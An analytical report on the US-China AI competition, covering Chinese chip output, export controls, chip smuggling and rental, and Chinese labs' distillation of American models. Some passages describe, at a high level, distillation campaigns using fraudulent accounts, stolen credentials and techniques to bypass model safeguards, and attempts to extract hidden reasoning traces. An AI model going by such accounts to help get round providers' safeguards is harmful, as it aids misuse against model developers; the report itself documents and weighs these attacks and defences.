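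AI companies need computing power for experiments as well as for training models and serving users. Training the final version of a model can take tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Before that, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which ideas work, and a lab with fewer chips can test fewer of them. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that scale is a growing advantage in all three activities for frontier AI.

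These activities need somewhat different chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire explains that training needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, while memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for answering users. He also notes that the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a country can make more chips every year and still fall further short of what its labs want.

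### Where the 4% comes from

Sullivan's first figure probably comes from the same analysis. McGuire multiplied the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia were likely to make by each chip's processing power. He found that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in his middle scenario, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

By number of chips, the share would be much higher. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, so Huawei's two million would equal about 30% of that. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, compared with about 4.5 million from Nvidia. The two measures differ so much because the average Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful. Either Sullivan or the reporters who paraphrased him seem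 to have said "chips" when the figure was for computing power. In ChinaTalk, McGuire argued that total computing power matters most, because a company can, to a point, make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

Other estimates of Chinese output are lower. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The institute expects American companies, including Nvidia and Google, to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, so Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much.

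### What limits Chinese production

The main limit is lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, cannot move much beyond the 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and can introduce faults, which tend to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

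High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, is another bottleneck. The United States put it under export controls in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025, enough for at least 750,000 finished chips, but a memory shortage would have limited Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000.

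The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may ease first. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in this technology. It describes the Chinese company CXMT as shipping in 2026 the memory that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. More memory would let Huawei finish more chips, but it would not make the processors much better.

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Those orders show strong demand for Chinese chips, but Feith says that Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. DeepSeek's researchers found that an earlier Huawei chip, the 910C, performed about 60% as well as an H100.

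### Whether 40% is plausible

The source of Sullivan's second figure is unclear, but readers can check it against a count of all the compute that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips by how China got them, mostly up to the end of 2025. It measured them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of an H100.

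| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

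A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but ChinaTalk expects the total to be right only within a factor of about ten.

China's total is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Stanford figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia designed about two thirds of the world's AI compute, so China's total is about 21% of Nvidia's. Only the top of ChinaTalk's range, at about 36% of Nvidia's, is close to 40%.

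Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, supports the same conclusion. It projects that in 2027 the United States will have six to seven times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, which puts China at 14% to 17% of the American level. If China were at 40%, the United States would have only 2.5 times as much.

Sullivan may have had better information than these analysts, especially about smuggling. He may also have been thinking of a different share. In ChinaTalk's count, rented chips make up 36% of China's compute, and rented and smuggled chips together make up 52%. About 40% would be a reasonable estimate of the share of China's compute that is rented or smuggled, but that is not what the newspaper reported.

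### How much comes from foreign chips

Sullivan's 4% and 40% figures seem to measure different things. They would imply that about nine tenths of China's compute is foreign only if both were shares of the same total, so that China made 4 of every 40 units it used. The 4% is probably one company's output in a single year, while the 40% seems to describe all the compute available to China, including chips from earlier years. The 40% also leaves out legal imports, because Sullivan mentioned only smuggling and remote access. ChinaTalk's count avoids these problems and gives a foreign share of 68%.

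The true foreign share could still be close to 90%, because many Chinese-branded chips contain foreign silicon. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Huawei 910B chips, which use one die each, and 650,000 910C chips, which use two. Together they needed about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of them. If it did, chips made entirely in China would provide only about 7% of the country's compute.

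Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many of the dies came from TSMC. McGuire suspects that the vast majority did, partly because the chips Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than the 910C. If he is right, Huawei's earlier output is a poor guide to what China can make once the Taiwanese dies run out.

### Licensed sales

Nvidia sold China its best chips until October 2022, and then a series of weaker ones, of which the H20 was the most important. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Together they have the computing power of only about 224,000 H100s, but this understates their value, because the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' queries. Washington let the sales resume that summer, but Beijing then restricted imports.

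The H200 is a much bigger concession because it has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

Actual sales seem to have fallen well short of that. The chips need export licences, which reportedly limit each customer to 75,000, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Washington still prohibits sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese customers. Chinese companies waited months before they could order any H200s, and then could do so only for certain institutions and uses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reported that shipments were still stalled in the spring.

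Approvals for nearly 900,000 chips in six months, which a House committee described in November, could change this. If the chips were all H200s and all reached China, they would provide about as much compute as all the Chinese companies' chips in ChinaTalk's count combined. But approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen as more cases have come to light. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

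Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. In the first, it counted chips that allegedly disappeared from legitimate supply chains, discounted doubtful claims and added an allowance for undetected cases. In the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The results were broadly similar, at about 530,000 and 700,000.

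Two cases account for almost 90% of the known diversions. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. They specifically allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

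Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since two countries' trade records rarely match.

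The 2026 figures are harder to explain as legitimate trade. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. They identified at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 and believe that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

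An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. That total is well above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and is for a later period. SemiAnalysis bases its 1.5-gigawatt figure partly on private data that it sells to clients, so outsiders can't fully check it.

### Renting chips abroad

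Chinese companies probably get more compute by renting it than in any other way. Until November 2026, most of this renting was legal, even for Blackwell chips that the companies could not buy. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents depends heavily on projects in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. It is also ChinaTalk's least certain figure, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

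ChinaTalk doubts that chips rented abroad are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. This seems mistaken, since during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other, and the researchers can be anywhere. The Carnegie Endowment considers rented compute more than sufficient for training frontier models, though not for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need chips on site.

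Kimi K3 may be an example. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire repeated the allegation to the Council on Foreign Relations but gave only the White House's side. If the allegation is true, China's best model at the time depended on chips outside China, and Washington could have made it much harder to train by closing one route to those chips.

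Moonshot would not necessarily have broken the law by renting such chips abroad, which was generally legal. The case would be different if someone had exported the chips to Thailand under false pretences.

### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The Commerce Department has since restricted this kind of rental under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

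According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the US government uses to rate chips. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

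The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

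Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export controls to cloud services, making the restriction harder to undo than a rule that the next administration could withdraw. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still described it as on the way.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that lawmakers were advancing new export-control bills in July. But the AI Overwatch Act does not appear to have become law by early December.

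### Whether the controls help or backfire

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is among the critics who think the controls push China towards self-reliance. The controls also cost Nvidia sales in China, which provided 20% to 25% of its revenue before they were imposed. In May 2026, Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, Forkast reported. Forkast also cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese companies will supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and will produce more than the country needs by 2028.

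Chinese chipmakers' rising market share is weaker evidence for Huang's argument than Huawei's growing revenue. If Nvidia's legal sales fall to zero, Huawei's share goes up even if it makes no more chips than before. Market shares also leave out smuggled and rented chips. Huawei's revenue growth suggests that the loss of American supplies has shifted spending to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

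McGuire replies that demand for compute in China is growing faster than Huawei can increase production, so companies there would buy American chips in addition to Chinese ones. He regards Beijing's refusal to admit the H20 as a negotiating tactic. But Beijing has since continued to push domestic chips, even though this has somewhat hurt China's own labs, so his explanation is less convincing.

Rhodium Group compared looser controls, which would send Chinese demand for rented compute through American cloud companies, with strict controls on rental and smuggling and an end to H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms by 2030 under each policy.

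| Policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth in Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether Chinese production is weak or strong. But Huang argues that the policy affects how much China produces. If looser controls led to weak Chinese production and strict controls led to strong production, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. Even then, strict controls would give it a larger advantage in the meantime, with about twelve times as much compute in 2027. On these numbers, strict controls would backfire by 2030 only if they helped Chinese chipmakers more than Rhodium Group's optimistic case assumes.

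Anthropic and others who expect AI to start improving itself soon want to use that advantage while it lasts. Huang expects more ordinary progress, in which case lost sales and a stronger Huawei matter more.

### Compute and algorithms

A large compute advantage may also matter less than Sullivan's explanation implies. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated.

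China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months, so roughly 32,000 of them could complete the run in that time. That is just over 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The country's dozens of labs share that total and use much of it to serve users, but one leading lab could plausibly assemble enough chips for such a run.

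This helps explain how Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute. Osmonbekov credits their efficiency, and Chan told Congress that China's AI industry had focused on efficiency partly because its access to large-scale compute was limited. The labs can also save some compute by training on American models' outputs.

Efficiency doesn't cancel out an advantage in chips. If both countries find a way to train the same model with half the compute, the country with six times as many chips can still do six times as much. Chinese labs gain ground only when they find methods that American labs lack, or learn American methods soon after they are discovered.

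Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. China's shortage therefore probably limits how many experiments its labs can run and how many users they can serve more than it limits their ability to train one strong model.

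## How much Chinese labs gain from American models' outputs

Bajraktari said that Chinese companies take a foreign technology "whether they steal it, distill it, or take the IP." There is strong evidence that Chinese labs distil American AI models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that this explains how close they are to the frontier. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a lab approach a stronger model's abilities with several times less compute, so losing it might set Chinese labs back by a few months. Nobody has measured the effect directly, and American companies tightened their defences too recently for the results to show.

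### What a model's outputs can teach

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival can collect only the text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, or text written by a model. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects article replying to accusations Anthropic made in February 2026, he calls this arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model.

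Answers are the easiest thing to copy, because a lab can collect good answers to many questions and train its own model to imitate them. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers, are more valuable because they also show how to reach the answer, so many American companies hide them. A lab can also copy agent behaviour by recording how a model uses tools, runs code and corrects its mistakes during a long task. In February, Lambert thought Claude was an especially good model to copy this behaviour from, but expected its advantage to fade within months.

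CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two further uses, in which the American model serves as an assistant instead of an example to imitate. It can remove errors from a lab's training data or grade the lab's own model during training. Grading is valuable for difficult work because only a very capable model can judge, for example, whether another has correctly rewritten a large program in a different language.

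All of this work runs on the American company's chips. Lambert sees distillation partly as a way for labs with more money than chips to buy extra compute, and thinks it is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### What a lab still has to do itself

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good work. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts difficult problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distillation can supply some of the text for the first stage and most of the examples for fine-tuning.

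American models' outputs help much less with reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert says generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. Chinese labs' published methods include this work. Lambert lists three rounds of reinforcement learning for GLM-5, a February 2026 model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), covering reasoning, agent tasks and general ability. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in a similar way on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.

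Distillation still helps indirectly. CNAS points out that a model with better fine-tuning solves more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. A lab that starts reinforcement learning with a distilled model can get more out of the same chips, but it still needs the chips, the practice problems and the engineers.

### Distillation, broken terms and theft

In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. The American companies object to distillation without permission. Their terms of service have long prohibited customers from using outputs to build competing models. Lambert notes that academics and small American developers used to worry about this rule, but that the companies never took action against them.

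Some of the methods that American companies describe go beyond breaking their terms and would be crimes regardless of how the buyer used the model. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's accusations in September 2026 included the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

Stealing a model's weights would be far more damaging than distilling it, because the thief would have the complete model, including everything it learned from reinforcement learning. The main public accusations concern outputs, not weights, and there is much more public evidence that Chinese labs have distilled American models than that they have stolen them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless called distillation "IP theft", and McGuire endorsed that description in his interview with the Council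 on Foreign Relations.

### What American companies have reported

The accusations go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI told Congress on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

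Anthropic published the first detailed numbers eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused Alibaba as well in June. In September it attributed over 151 million more exchanges to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

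The table gives these figures and rough token equivalents, based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He applied that assumption only to the February figures.

| Company | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
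| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 (22 April to 5 June) | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026 (May to July) | Over 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to affect its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. Alibaba's totals are far larger, although the two periods overlap and the exchanges may have been shorter. Much of the text probably never became training data, because labs often generate many tokens to get a few good examples.

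Anthropic's records are the best evidence that Chinese labs collect this material, since outsiders can't see who uses Claude. But Anthropic competes with these labs and wants Washington to restrict them, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. More importantly, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a lab's model learned from them. Lambert says that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and that finding out what works is itself a research problem.

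CNAS makes a reasonable case that the labs gain something. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if this effort weren't helping them. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." This evidence suggests that distillation is useful but doesn't show how much the labs gain from it.

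### What the government and SCSP add

In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used proxy accounts and techniques to bypass models' safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported.

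The memorandum also concedes that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but only appear comparable on select benchmarks. If that is right, distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that the memorandum's claim was no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But its successor, GLM-5.2, was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks in British and American government tests in July, which weakens his example.

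In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

In October, Bajraktari's think tank, SCSP, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, with an interactive version called Minding the Gap. The report counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Its figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million, but the difference is probably rounding, since Anthropic's February total of "over 16 million" plus Alibaba's 28.8 million makes 44.8 million. More importantly, the total leaves out the 151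 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September.

SCSP is more cautious than Bajraktari was at Harvard. It describes the counts as allegations from the companies and acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances. It also plots the gap on Epoch AI's index, where the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to about 9 by November. "Convergence does not establish causation," it warns. The lead also grew during 2025 even though Chinese labs were apparently still distilling, which is another reason for caution.

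Reuters separately reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several institutions with military links had trained systems on American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Published papers are stronger evidence than an accusation because the researchers describe their own methods. But those systems were for defence, so they reveal little about how Chinese labs build frontier models.

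### Why Kimi K3 calls itself Claude

McGuire cites two signs that Moonshot distilled Claude to build Kimi K3. When users ask K3 what it is, they often get the answer "Claude", and its writing resembles Claude Fable's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

K3's answer is good evidence that its training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how that text got there. Moonshot could have collected it directly, but people also post Claude's answers online, and K3 could have been trained on the output of another model that was itself trained on Claude's. The resemblance to Fable is somewhat better evidence of direct collection, because Fable was so new that less of its writing was in circulation.

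Anthropic put Fable on general sale in June, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model that size takes much longer than five weeks to train, so Fable's outputs could have improved only the last stages of training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of Fable's or Mythos's class, which is consistent with Kratsios's accusation.

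The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds indirect evidence of distillation in K3's weak results on cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced cyberattack requests, so a lab that relied on Claude's outputs would collect few examples, and K3 is much weaker there than on general tests. But Moonshot may have worked harder on coding and office tasks because they earn money. CNAS raises the same objection to inferring distillation from any such pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic also says that Zhipu distilled American models' cyber skills, so the safeguards did not stop everyone.

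### How much distillation contributes

A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because only the lab has the model and its data, and a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute can keep up. It starts with DeepSeek's experiments using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a maths competition, close to R1's 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a very small model can't gain all the abilities of the model used to train it.

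The saving in compute varied greatly between tests. To reach a given score, the student models needed at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute on one set of maths problems, but only several times less on difficult science questions. Epoch AI suspects that results on single tests exaggerate the benefit, so it also considers broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on six times fewer tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons.

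Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills by several times, but less than tenfold. That would make up for much of a Chinese lab's disadvantage in training, but not all. Distillation can also make a model cheaper to run, because a smaller model can learn much of what a larger one does. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small distilled models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

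### Those who think its role is exaggerated

Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. They are right that it is standard, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously and gave no measurements, but the second view fits the technical evidence better.

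A commentary from Fudan University focuses on American motives, describing the April memorandum as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. That may well be the motive, but the accusation could still be accurate.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disputes that Chinese progress would stop or slow greatly without American models. It accepts that American outputs give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese labs' abilities, and doubts even more that anyone could express its effect as a number of months.

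Lambert discussed the question with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, in a podcast published on 22 September, two weeks before the Harvard forum. About 13 minutes of the episode, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, are headed "Does distillation explain the gap?" Lambert wrote in his introduction that both men were very uncertain about where AI was heading. Both follow Chinese labs closely and still treat the distillation question as open, which is a good reason to distrust confident answers from either government.

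In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation really contributes before they impose new restrictions on AI models.

### If Chinese labs lost access

Epoch AI's guess can be roughly converted into months of progress. According to McGuire, the compute used in frontier training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year. Kaplan of Anthropic says better algorithms have contributed even more than extra compute. If the two contribute equally, the frontier's effective compute, which combines them, grows about 18-fold a year (4.2 × 4.2). At that rate, a lab that lost a threefold saving would need about four and a half months to make up for it (12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 18). A lab that lost a fivefold saving would need nearly seven months.

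By this estimate, a lag of five months could become ten or twelve. That would be a serious but one-time setback. Chinese labs would resume their progress from a lower level, and the gap would keep growing only if they were also short of chips or ideas. The real effect would probably be smaller, since algorithms have contributed more than compute and the labs would look for other models to learn from.

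In *How distillation is used today*, published in August, Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to teach others and are easier to modify and experiment with. A Chinese lab can therefore already learn from another Chinese lab's model without breaking anyone's terms. CNAS warns that one company that successfully distils an American model can pass the benefit on to all the others. This also means that cutting off access now would not undo what Chinese labs have already learned.

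Lambert and McGuire disagree about how serious distillation is, but both doubt that American companies can stop it completely and think restricting chips would do more. Lambert considers stopping distillation far harder than controlling physical goods. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more optimistic about technical defences.

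### Whether tighter access has slowed China

American companies have since provided an early test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gave early evidence that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data because of new defences. OpenAI followed on 20 November. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers lose out too, because a model's reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

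Chinese labs won't necessarily learn less if they collect less reasoning. OpenAI found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that seemed effective at first stopped working once the student had further reinforcement learning, after which approximate reasoning could be as useful as exact reasoning. OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. Chinese labs do a great deal of it, so the second result probably fits them better.

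If distillation is crucial, Chinese progress should have slowed after October. The American lead on Artificial Analysis's index did grow in November and early December, but mostly because the best American score jumped. Chinese models released in those weeks could also have used data collected before the defences changed. The November rule on renting chips abroad also took effect during this period, so if Chinese labs fall further behind in the coming months, it will be hard to tell how much is due to distillation and how much to compute.

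The earlier record doesn't show how much distillation helped either. The lag shrank between December 2025 and July 2026, while Anthropic was reporting increasingly large distillation campaigns. This is consistent with distillation helping, but Moonshot also built a much larger model in those months, allegedly with banned American chips. In a December episode of *Interconnects*, Lambert still put Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure.

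Private tests offer a second check, since a model that has only imitated another's answers to familiar questions should do worse on unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek V4, for example, looked much further behind on the American government's partly private tests than on the benchmarks its developer chose. Similarly, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's old index, but eight closed models beat it in October on a new version with many more private questions.

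The new version also had harder science questions and longer tasks, so secrecy explains only part of the fall. Any lab can also train its model to do well on public tests without distilling another lab's model. Lambert thinks the best open-weight developers do this "a little" and also cover a narrower range of skills than the American labs. Poor results on private tests therefore show that a model is weaker than it looked, but not that its developer distilled an American model.

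The next major Chinese models will be a better test, because their developers will have done more of the training since October. Lambert expected GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5 around the turn of the year and predicted substantial gains. If distillation has produced most of Chinese labs' recent progress, those gains should be smallest in coding and agent tasks, the skills that Anthropic says the labs most wanted from Claude. A shortage of chips would slow progress more evenly across skills.

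## Whether cheap open-weight models matter more than the frontier

On the AI marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models now process more text than American ones. Closed models, most of them American, still bring in most of the money. China could gain more from AI than its position behind the frontier suggests if most of AI's value came from routine work, or if wide use gave China a lasting hold over the people using its models. There is little evidence of either so far.

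### Downloads and derivatives

Developers publish and download most open-weight models through Hugging Face, an American website. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than four fifths of the Chinese total.

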